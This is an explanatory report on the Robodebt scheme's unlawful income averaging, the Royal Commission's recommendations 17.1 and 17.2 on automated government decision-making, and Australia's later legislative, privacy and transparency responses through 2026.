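# The Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decision-making

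## What Robodebt did and what the Royal Commission recommended

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government, between 2015 and 2020, demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared the earnings people had declared to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office. A computer program then turned many of the differences into debts, using a calculation that the law did not permit. In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. She delivered her report on 7 July 2023. Two of its recommendations, 17.1 and 17.2, deal with automated decision-making across the federal government.

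Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer program to make all or part of an administrative decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a Senate committee, also counts programs that only recommend a decision to an official or gather facts for it. Some programs use machine learning to derive patterns from past cases, while others follow fixed rules written by people. Fixed-rule programs are common in Australian agencies, and AUSPUBLAW's review *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) describes their "if this then that" logic as suited only to decisions that leave no room for judgement. Robodebt used fixed rules. The government had hoped to use artificial intelligence, but according to Colquhoun's *The Robodebt Scandal* (2023), the national science agency's data unit warned that the data might not be good enough.

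### From a tax record to a debt

Welfare recipients told DHS what they had earned each fortnight, because benefits depend on fortnightly income. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a period of up to a full financial year. For years before Robodebt, DHS had compared the two records and treated a mismatch as a reason to review the recipient's file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. DHS might raise a debt only after these checks.

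Robodebt treated the mismatch itself as evidence against the recipient. The Commission's overview, reproduced in full in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the process. DHS sent the person the employer's figure and told them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the figure was right, the program divided the figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging. If the average exceeded what a person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. DHS then recovered the money from current benefits, from tax refunds or through debt collectors, and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

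Recipients now had the burden of proof. They had to document wages from as long as five years earlier, although DHS's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots about 60 per cent of recipients never responded. People who logged in and confirmed a correct annual total were not warned that the program would spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online, because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

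### A simplified example

Suppose that a person works for the first half of a year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The job ends. For the next 13 fortnights the person earns nothing, receives benefit and truthfully declares an income of zero. Suppose also that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, and that the employer has reported A$26,000 for the year without saying when the job ended. (The real rates and rules were more complicated.)

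| | Fortnights 1–13: working, no benefit | Fortnights 14–26: on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | Not applicable | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | Not applicable | (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 |

The program calculates a false overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

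Now take someone who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it while on benefit. The same arithmetic gives the same A$450 a fortnight, and this time it is right. Both people earned A$26,000 over the year, so the annual total cannot distinguish them. One recipient described in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* closely matches the false case. They worked full-time for six months, then studied on a student payment, and their wages were averaged over the whole year. In 2014, about 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. DHS's own analysis that year showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

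### A working program and an unlawful rule

The Social Security Act 1991 ties benefit to what a person earns in each fortnight, because the payment is meant to support people in fortnights when they earn little. The Act allowed a form of income averaging in narrow circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials used averaging occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been steady, but Robodebt used it without that other evidence.

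The program produced the A$5,850 debt because its designers meant it to divide the pay evenly. The system also had programming errors. It sometimes deleted income that a person had declared, and it could count the same wages twice when an employer's name did not match. But fixing these errors would not have removed the debt. A tester who checked the code against its specification would have passed this calculation, so finding the defect required checking the specification against the Act.

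In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the Act, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to ministers on a Cabinet committee in March 2015 nevertheless didn't mention averaging, and stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers during the drafting of that proposal, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people Holmes had referred to the anti-corruption commission.

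### Scale and end

DHS ran pilots in 2015 and fully opened the online system in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had once handled in a year. Public criticism was intense by January 2017, but most of the reviews came after that. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews, about four in five of them under later versions of the scheme.

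Australian law offers two main ways to contest a decision like this. In merits review, another official or a tribunal reconsiders the case and makes the correct or preferable decision. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the original decision was lawful. Tribunal members had been setting aside averaged debts since 2017, but the scheme continued. Two applications for judicial review in the Federal Court in 2019 stopped it. DHS recalculated the debt of the first applicant, Madeleine Masterton, to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He answered in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question.

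On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged data alone. It then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. No judge decided the point at a contested trial, but by then the government's own advice gave it few grounds to argue otherwise. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Ministers had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Attorney-General's Department records the Commission's estimate that Robodebt cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

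### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) first said that the Commonwealth "should consider" legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It then set out three measures for any service that uses automated decision-making.

People affected by a decision should have a clear path to review. Robodebt's notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount, and a sum is hard to dispute without that explanation. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission as saying that people should know when they are subject to ADM and how to challenge the result.

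The Royal Commission also recommended that departments state on their websites that they use ADM and explain in plain language how it works. For Robodebt, one sentence would have been enough: "We divide your yearly pay equally among the fortnights." Anyone who had worked for only half the year could have seen that this method assigned them income in fortnights when they earned nothing.

The remaining measure is to make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. Business rules state law and policy in "if this, then that" form, and the code carries them out. The Commission called Robodebt's rules "extremely rigid". Once in place, they ran unchanged until a person rewrote them. Rigid rules repeat an error in every case they apply to, but they also make the error easier to catch, because a lawyer who finds one bad rule has found the fault in all the debts that depend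 on it.

Recommendation 17.2 is that the Commonwealth "should consider" creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor and audit ADM. An audit examines how a whole system works and whom it affects, while a review examines the decision in one person's case. The body would look at technical aspects and at fairness, bias and "client usability". DHS had launched Robodebt without testing its screens on users and had put that testing off until 2017. The Commission reasoned, as Colquhoun quotes it, that "periodic independent audits should supplement the accountability of decision making". It also warned that AI more complex than fixed rules could do greater harm, because of the speed and scale of its use and because people would find it harder to trace a failure to its cause. It still accepted that automation "done well" could make services faster and more consistent.

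Neither recommendation requires a human to take part in decisions. This is a little surprising, because the same chapter describes the removal of the human element as "a key factor in the harm" and calls for systems with "human agency" at their centre. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* saw the need for a human in the loop as the report's main message. The scheme's history only partly supports him. Staff raised averaged debts by hand in 2015, before the online system existed, and from 2017 a manual step came before the program could average anyone's income, but both periods produced unlawful debts. Automation explains much of the scale and distress, but a person applying an unlawful rule also produces an unlawful debt. Open rules and outside audits at least allow the rule itself to be checked.

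### The government's answer

Sources disagree about how many recommendations Holmes made. Her report contains 56 numbered recommendations and a final unnumbered item, which calls for the repeal of the section of the Freedom of Information Act that exempts Cabinet documents. The Commission's own list includes that item, for a total of 57. In its November 2023 response, the government counted "56 recommendations and one closing observation", which allowed it to accept all 56, some "in principle", while refusing the repeal.

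The government put recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 in the stronger category, "accepts". The weaker category, "accepts in principle", was for cases where the government shared the aim but preferred another means or wanted to think further. The distinction means less than usual here, because accepting a recommendation to consider something commits the government only to considering it.

The wording of the government's reply to recommendation 17.1 supports this. The Commission used "consider" only for legislation, and used "should" for each of the measures on review, explanation and published rules. The government said it would give "consideration" to review paths and transparency as well. It mentioned enabling independent scrutiny but did not commit to releasing business rules or algorithms. Elsewhere in the same document, ministers went further, saying they had committed to developing a comprehensive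 and consistent legal framework in line with the Commission's principles. In response to 17.2, they promised to ensure "appropriate oversight" of automation and to consider whether a new or expanded body should provide it.

A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed 28 of the 56 recommendations as implemented and the other 28, including 17.1 and 17.2, as ongoing. It marks 17.1 with an asterisk, along with three other recommendations that call for changes to Acts of Parliament. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the legal framework over 2024–25.

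## One legal framework for automated decisions

Federal agencies already automate decisions under many separate Acts. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counts 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decision-making, in areas such as welfare, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Parliament added these provisions one at a time over more than two decades, and they differ in what they allow and what they require of agencies. The Royal Commission criticised this piecemeal approach, and the "consistent legal framework" in its recommendation 17.1 would replace it with common rules.

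### Authority to automate and safeguards on automation

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, inserted in 2001, is one of the older provisions. It allows the Secretary, who heads the department, to use computer programs for any decision the Secretary may make under social security law, and it treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own. It doesn't require anyone to test the program or to tell people that a program decided their case.

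The department cites the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024 as an example of newer practice. The Act creates a register of the names that organisations display as the sender of a text message. If the communications regulator automates decisions under the Act, its chair must announce this on the regulator's website and list the provisions involved. The Act therefore requires more openness about automation towards companies registering a sender name than section 6A requires towards people on welfare.

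The Acts differ in wording and scope. Most refer to a "computer program", but others use "electronic means" or "methods (including technologies)". Some provisions cover only particular decisions, others cover every decision under an Act, and a few also cover actions such as investigations.

All of these provisions give authority to automate, which an agency needs whenever the computer itself makes a decision under legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the government's bills, and its *Instructor Guidance Note*, last updated on 5 March 2026, treats express authority as a requirement in such cases. Safeguards, by contrast, govern how an agency uses its authority, for example by requiring it to test the system or notify the people affected.

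Legal authority to automate decisions was not enough to make Robodebt lawful. Section 6A had been in force for 14 years when the scheme began, but it lets a program make only the decisions that the Secretary could lawfully make. The Secretary could not lawfully raise a debt on averaged income alone, so the program could not either. The Attorney-General's Department says that administrative law applies whether a human or a computer decides. Copying section 6A into every other Act would make the law consistent, but it would not have prevented any of the debts.

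One safeguard in the consultation paper addresses the fault more directly. It would require whoever controls an automated system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on grounds an officer could lawfully have used. In 2015 this duty would have obliged a particular official to ask whether an officer could raise a debt from averaged income. Lawyers had already doubted this in late 2014, but the scheme went ahead. So the duty would probably have helped only if someone outside the department could enforce it.

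### What counts as a decision

A framework for automated decisions has to define a decision. Australian courts use the High Court's test from *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), which applies to the main federal statute on judicial review. Under this test, a decision is generally something "final or operative and determinative". A conclusion that an official reaches on the way to the outcome does not usually qualify, unless the Act the official is applying provides for it separately and it resolves a substantive issue.

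Computers do much of their work before the final decision. The consultation paper describes systems that extract data for an official, analyse the data and prompt the official, or recommend a decision that the official then signs with little or no analysis of their own. Under the *Bond* test, the official who signs has made the decision and the computer has only assisted. If safeguards applied only to decisions made by computers, an agency could avoid them by having an official sign each decision, even if its staff adopted every recommendation.

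The department accepted that some automation affects the outcome so heavily that the same safeguards may be appropriate. It raised the option of covering "administrative action", a wider term than "decision" that includes holding hearings, investigating and performing other statutory functions. It was concerned about the cost, since agencies would also have to comply when an action had no direct effect on anyone's rights. A framework limited to decisions could miss actions like the Robodebt letter asking a recipient to explain a mismatch. The letter settled nothing, so it was arguably not a decision, but it moved the burden of proof onto the recipient.

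*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) exposed a different gap. A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum, including interest, from a taxpayer. He paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the official had never reached the conclusion in the letter. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the technology agencies use.

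The ruling disadvantaged a man who had relied on a letter in his favour. The same reasoning might let an agency disown other computer-generated letters. Section 6A avoids this problem within its own field by attributing the program's decision to the Secretary. Under OPC's guidance, drafters should now do something similar in new provisions by nominating a person, usually by title, who has ultimate responsibility for the computer's decision.

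*Pintarich* applies less clearly to an official who signs a computer's proposal without reading it. The signature outwardly expresses a conclusion, but the official may have given it very little thought. A court might find that the official made no decision, or made one unlawfully by failing to consider the case. A framework could resolve this uncertainty by applying its safeguards wherever a computer's output largely determines the result, whether or not someone signs.

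### Automating judgement

A discretionary decision calls for judgement, so more than one outcome may be lawful on the same facts. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official must consider the individual case. A program that applies fixed criteria settles the choice in advance for everyone. For this reason the Administrative Review Council, which advises the government on administrative law, concluded in 2004 that computer systems should not exercise discretion. It said they could assist an official exercising discretion, as long as they did not steer the official towards a particular result.

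OPC's guidance of March 2026 is more permissive than the council's, which told agencies not to automate discretion. Its examples of judgement include whether someone is "fit and proper", has made reasonable efforts or has appropriate qualifications. An agency that wants to automate such decisions should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking OPC for a draft, and should expect Senate committees to examine whether the system would apply set criteria inflexibly. OPC says the guidance is not official policy.

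The issue became urgent with a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defined these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. That covers most of what the council had reserved for people. The reference to a state of mind may be a response to *Pintarich*. Many statutes let an official act once "satisfied" of something, and a computer can meet that condition only if the law treats it as satisfied.

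The government's general case for automation in the consultation paper is that computers decide faster, treat similar cases identically and reduce human bias. This argument has some force even for decisions that involve judgement, because two assessors may offer different support to people with the same needs. But identical treatment helps only if the system's data capture the differences that matter. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, argued that averages are the wrong basis for health and disability decisions because people's circumstances vary so much. The department's own paper also lists the inflexible use of preset criteria among the risks of automating discretion.

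iTnews reported that Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner who co-directs the Human Technology Institute, found this level of automation especially concerning where people's most basic rights were at stake and wanted much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions. He pointed out that the bill would instead make automated NDIS decisions harder to review. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) accepted that humans do not always make better decisions than machines, but similarly objected that the bill wound back many of the protections that apply when a person decides. This objection is harder to answer than a general distrust of computers, because a government confident in its system would have less reason to limit review of its decisions.

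The Senate passed the bill on 18 August 2026 by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting. The House of Representatives passed it the next day, and it received royal assent on 20 August. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger 2026) reports that the law kept the power to automate and "removes the right of appeal". The article is strongly critical of the bill, and that phrase goes further than Santow's complaint that review would be harder. Parliament can restrict merits review, but an ordinary Act cannot take away the High Court's constitutional power to stop federal officials from acting unlawfully. That power would be of little help to most participants, because a High Court case is slow and expensive and cannot replace a lawful but poor judgement with a better one.

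### The framework's progress

The government passed this law while its general framework was still in development. The Attorney-General's Department had consulted the public on the framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The department's consultation web page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), records discussions with 46 stakeholders, including disability and welfare advocates, legal aid commissions, unions, business groups and academics. The department also received 41 submissions and ran a public survey.

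The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a summary published that August, gives the results of a survey that only 20 people answered. The results are in percentages, so each person counts for five percentage points. Eighteen people said that being able to ask for a review was very important, and the other two skipped the question. Ten wanted stricter rules for computers than for people, eight wanted the same rules and nobody wanted looser ones. Of the six who described an experience with an automated decision, four called it negative or very negative.

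The answers gave less support to consistency, the central idea of recommendation 17.1. Seven respondents thought that all agencies should follow the same rules, while 11 thought that agencies should be able to adapt the rules to their own needs or those of the public. These answers are almost no guide to public opinion, because the respondents were few and had chosen to take part. The submissions and meetings are better evidence of what informed groups wanted, and in them the department found support for consistency across government. The two positions are compatible if the framework sets minimum duties for every agency and lets each agency add to them.

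The August 2025 summary gave no timetable. It described the department as "considering the development of" a framework and the feedback as under consideration. By March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) was more definite, stating in its response to a Senate inquiry into AI that the department was developing a "consistent legislative framework" with safeguards and transparency requirements. The framework would be technology-neutral, so the same rules could cover fixed-rule programs and AI.

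In July 2026 six ministers named the ADM framework as one of five AI safety priorities. According to The Lawyer Mag's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026), the others concern online safety, privacy, workplaces and consumer law. In the entry on ADM, published by the Attorney-General's Department, the ministers promised to "better regulate" its use in federal agencies but did not mention legislation or set a date. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, pointed out that this "renewed" commitment repeated a recommendation from July 2023. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing, to ensure the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable".

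The government says it needs time mainly because the framework has to fit with existing legislation and with reforms to AI and privacy law. This reason has some merit. In 2024 the department aligned its proposals closely with planned mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but by March 2026 the government was describing an approach to AI that built on existing laws. A framework enacted early in 2025 might soon have needed changes.

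But the department's consultation paper states that most federal automated decision-making runs on relatively simple fixed rules, so the government could have required agencies to test those systems and disclose their use before settling its AI policy. It also did not wait for the framework before introducing new powers to automate, as the NDIS law shows. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Patricia Sparrow, who heads Council on the Ageing Australia, said the government should not automate important decisions today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

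### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, has pressed the same point. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (March 2026), she proposed a mandatory framework with compliance duties scaled to risk. "This government talks a big game about never repeating Robodebt," she said in August in *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), and she complained that it had put no policy in place to make a repeat less likely. On 7 September she introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which Ryan seconded.

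The bill would add safeguards but give agencies no new authority to automate decisions. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks Parliament, describes it as regulating automation that other laws permit. Provisions such as section 6A would therefore remain, with a common set of duties added. The bill applies to "significant automated administrative action" by Commonwealth bodies. That wording covers more than final decisions, so an agency would find it harder to avoid the rules by having an official sign at the end. The bill's reach would depend largely on how officials and courts interpret "significant".

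The bill would prohibit unlawful automation. People can already challenge an unlawful decision, but a prohibition aimed at the system could matter because people challenged Robodebt's debts one at a time for years while the program kept producing them. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. This is close to the Administrative Review Council's 2004 position but at odds with the NDIS law. The effect on disability decisions would depend on how broad the exceptions are.

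Before automating an action that the bill covers, an agency would have to assess the risks. Once the system was running, the agency would have to notify the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation. For high-risk systems, an official would need the power to override the computer's decision with their own, and existing avenues of review would stay open. The bill would also create a public register of automated systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, power to review and audit them. It thus takes up recommendation 17.2 as well as 17.1, by expanding an existing body's role instead of creating a new body.

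In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney argues that a single standard would stop Parliament from "putting out spot fires one broken system at a time". She cites a consultation with more than 760 people in her electorate, in which nearly 80 per cent of those she surveyed wanted mandatory rules in legislation. Her consultation included far more people than the department's, which had 20 respondents, but it covered only one electorate and does not represent the country. Her speech to Parliament overstated the government's commitment, which was only to consider a framework and a monitoring body.

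The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. It has a majority in the House of Representatives, where the bill must pass first. OPAX's record, dated 7 September 2026, lists the bill at the second reading stage, with no recorded votes. The House has removed four of Chaney's earlier bills, introduced between 2023 and 2025, from its list of pending business.

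## Explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules

Recommendation 17.1 would have agencies tell the public more about their automated decisions. Transparency covers four kinds of disclosure that help different people.

| Disclosure | Who can use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement that an agency uses ADM | Journalists, MPs, advocacy groups | Learning which systems to ask about |
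| A plain-language account of how the system works | People it affects and their advisers | Checking whether the method fits their circumstances |
| Notice and reasons in an individual case | The person affected, and anyone reviewing the decision | Correcting facts and deciding whether to challenge the result |
| Business rules or code | Lawyers for the rules, programmers for the code | Comparing the rules with the Act, and the code with the rules |

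The recommendation lists the public statement, the plain-language account and the rules. It does not mention notice or reasons, although the Attorney-General's Department points out that the Commission wrote elsewhere in its report that people should know or understand the reasons for automated decisions about them.

### What disclosure would have shown about Robodebt

Disclosing only that DHS used a computer to check earnings would not have revealed that Robodebt was unlawful, because the same statement could have described a lawful system. Statistics would have been more useful, because Robodebt's roughly fiftyfold jump in volume would have given readers a reason to ask what had changed. The Attorney-General's Department has raised the option of regular public reporting on how much each agency automates.

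A plain-language account of income averaging would have alerted people with irregular work to the factual error. Most would not have known that the method was also unlawful, because recognising that takes some knowledge of the Social Security Act. Welfare lawyers had that knowledge and could have recognised the unlawfulness from one paragraph on a website.

If each letter had given reasons, recipients could have seen how DHS calculated the amount and responded with payslips or a request for review. But many of the letters went to old addresses, and each successful reply would have corrected only one debt while DHS kept applying the same rule.

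Access to the code would have helped people find the separate programming errors, such as the double counting of wages. Someone who read only the business rules would probably have missed the double counting, because the designers never intended it.

Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would probably have exposed the error to lawyers outside government fairly quickly. It might not have stopped the scheme, since DHS carried on despite tribunal rulings against averaged debts. Publication might have led to earlier court cases, but only if somebody had been willing to bring them.

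### The duty to publish under freedom of information law

Agencies must already publish much of this. The Information Publication Scheme in the Freedom of Information Act 1982 requires them to release certain information without waiting for a request. This includes their decision-making powers and their "operational information", meaning the rules, policies and procedures that staff apply when they make decisions or recommendations affecting the public. They must keep the material accurate, complete and up to date.

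Section 10 of the Act gives this duty some force by barring an agency from disadvantaging a person under an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. A Robodebt recipient who knew that DHS would average their income could have sent in fortnightly pay records first, so section 10 might have protected people if DHS had not published the averaging rule. The Act goes further here than recommendation 17.1, which sets no consequence for failing to publish a rule.

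The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates freedom of information and privacy, has checked whether agencies use the scheme to disclose automated decision-making (ADM). It published the results on 21 January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Its staff identified 64 statutes that authorise 23 agencies to automate decisions. In October 2025 they read each agency's website, publication plan and AI transparency statement, and ran keyword searches, to see whether a member of the public could find out with fairly simple searches if the agency used ADM.

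Only four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making (ADM). Nine more mentioned it without confirming that they used it, for example in a data strategy or a definition of "decision-making". The other ten did not mention it at all. None of the 23 had published a policy or guideline on ADM, so the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) gave none of them its top rating. One agency mentioned an ADM governance policy in its AI statement, but the reviewers could not find the policy on its website.

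The four agencies that disclosed their use of ADM were the tax office, the health department, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and Services Australia (formerly DHS). Services Australia has a web page describing three broad types of automation, and its privacy notices warn people when a service may use ADM. Veterans' Affairs lists the services involved and the Acts that authorise automation. The tax office provides a case study on franking credits, which are tax credits attached to company dividends. But OAIC found that none of the four made clear how they used ADM in practice.

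OAIC did not ask agencies for this study whether they used ADM, and some with authority to automate may never have done so. The 19 agencies that disclosed nothing definite were therefore not necessarily hiding anything. OAIC also looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and submissions. The study's text counts two agencies that probably used ADM without disclosing it, but its table of results shows three. Either figure is probably a minimum, because the reviewers relied on web searches. OAIC withheld the names of the agencies it suspected, so people who deal with them are no better informed.

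One of the OAIC's anonymous examples is a regulator that stated on its website that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC found from the explanatory statement to a legislative instrument that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. This use is harmless and probably sensible, but a reader of the website would not have learned about it.

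The OAIC recommended that every agency with authority to use ADM publish the relevant statute and state whether it uses the power. Agencies that do should describe the types of system they use, from simple calculators to machine learning, list the decisions involved with clear examples, and publish their policies on when and how they automate. This would cover the public statement in recommendation 17.1 and much of the plain-language account, but not necessarily the business rules. For example, an agency could publish a policy of automating only decisions that need no judgement without disclosing that it averaged people's income.

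OAIC also acknowledged that its own guidelines did not tell agencies to disclose ADM, and promised to name ADM in them as an example of operational information. In OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*, the Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, said that the scheme "requires this type of information to be available to the public". In its submission on the revised guidelines, the Attorney-General's Department wrote more cautiously that the scheme "may require disclosure of ADM use". The Department of Education supported transparency in principle but wanted any extra administrative burden to be "appropriate and well-targeted".

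### Privacy policies and AI statements

A further duty begins on 10 December 2026, under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. It applies to businesses covered by the Act as well as to government agencies, so it reaches well beyond the government services that concerned the Royal Commission. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, a law firm's guide, the duty applies when an organisation uses personal information in a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty covers decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

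According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the privacy policy must then state:

- the kinds of personal information the programs use;
- the kinds of decisions the programs make alone;
- the kinds of decisions in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the result.

The last item covers systems that leave the final step to an official. HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that the duty may apply to ordinary software even when a person makes the final decision.

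OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) asked for views on the duty in May 2026. One submitter, Jayden Spudvilas-Powell, who founded a civic-legal lab, was concerned about automation that affects people before any final decision. techpartner.news' *OAIC seeks input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* reports his argument that people should be able to see when a system moves them into a higher-risk queue, and to challenge poor data behind the move. OAIC released its guidance on 30 September, about ten weeks before the duty begins. Its announcement, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), refers to programs that "make or inform" significant decisions, wording that could include his example.

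The duty is weak because it requires disclosure only of the kinds of information used and the kinds of decision made. Under it, DHS would have had to state that it used employment income from the tax office to decide whether people had been overpaid. That statement would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed that DHS averaged the income. The Attorney-General's Department did not expect privacy policies to contain enough detail to compromise commercially sensitive systems or the detection of wrongdoing. The new duty therefore provides the public statement in recommendation 17.1 but not the explanation of how the process works, and it does not make any rules available to experts. However, the duty's regulator, the OAIC, has started to use stronger powers, announcing its first infringement and compliance notices under privacy law on 3 December 2026 (OAIC, 2026).

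The government's AI policy, in force since September 2024, separately requires agencies to publish statements about their approach to AI. These statements include uses of AI unrelated to decisions, which recommendation 17.1 does not cover. But they are a poor substitute for ADM, because Robodebt ran on fixed rules and DHS could have truthfully left it out of an AI statement.

APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a page on an independent site that uses an AI model to summarise changes, records that OAIC claimed in its own statement until October 2026 that it did not use AI for any of its functions. OAIC then rewrote the statement to disclose AI use in areas such as case management and public advice, and committed not to use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. Such disclosure is useful, but someone with a complaint before OAIC would not learn from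 it how a particular tool had handled their file.

### Notice and reasons for the person affected

People see these documents only if they look for them. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that members of the public do not typically check legislation or government websites to find out whether a computer decided their case. Its 2024 consultation paper therefore raised the option of notifying people in writing, either before the decision, perhaps through a declaration on the application form, or with the result. The department worried that agencies would send huge numbers of notices about routine decisions and people would stop reading them. This is a good argument for exempting trivial decisions, but it hardly applies to a letter demanding thousands of dollars, which the agency has to send anyway.

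Telling people that a computer was involved in a decision does not explain the result. Australian common law gives people no general right to reasons, but statutes often do. Someone entitled to have a decision reviewed by the Administrative Review Tribunal, or by a court under the main judicial review Act, can usually ask for a statement of reasons. The department considers that these rights should apply equally to automated decisions and probably already do, so a new right could duplicate them. But people have to ask for a statement, and someone who receives a confidently worded government letter with a plausible annual income on it may see no reason to.

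In September 2023 the government agreed to add another right, to request "meaningful information about how automated decisions are made". iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent* reported that the answers were to be "jargon-free and comprehensible", and that the government planned to legislate in 2024. The 2024 amendment created the duty about privacy policies but not this right. The department then said it would consider the right in later privacy reforms and alongside the ADM framework.

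The next privacy package came out in August 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) describes roughly 40 proposals, including a right to have large digital platforms erase personal data, but no right to request information about an automated decision. The contents list of the exposure draft, the department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), has no part on such a right either. Two law firms listed agreed reforms that the government had left out, in Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform* and Sparke Helmore's *A new era for privacy in Australia*, but neither list mentions this right.

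One change in the draft could help a little by making clear that an organisation "collects" personal information when it generates it by data analysis. An averaged fortnightly income would then more clearly count as personal information, and a person might obtain the figure through the existing right of access to their data. The agency would still not have to explain how it had produced the figure. The agreed right would have gone further than the general website explanation in recommendation 17.1, because it would have given individuals an answer on request.

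### Objections to publishing rules and algorithms

None of these duties clearly fulfils the last measure in recommendation 17.1, making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The freedom of information scheme comes closest, but it has exemptions. The Attorney-General's Department set out several reasons for caution in its consultation paper.

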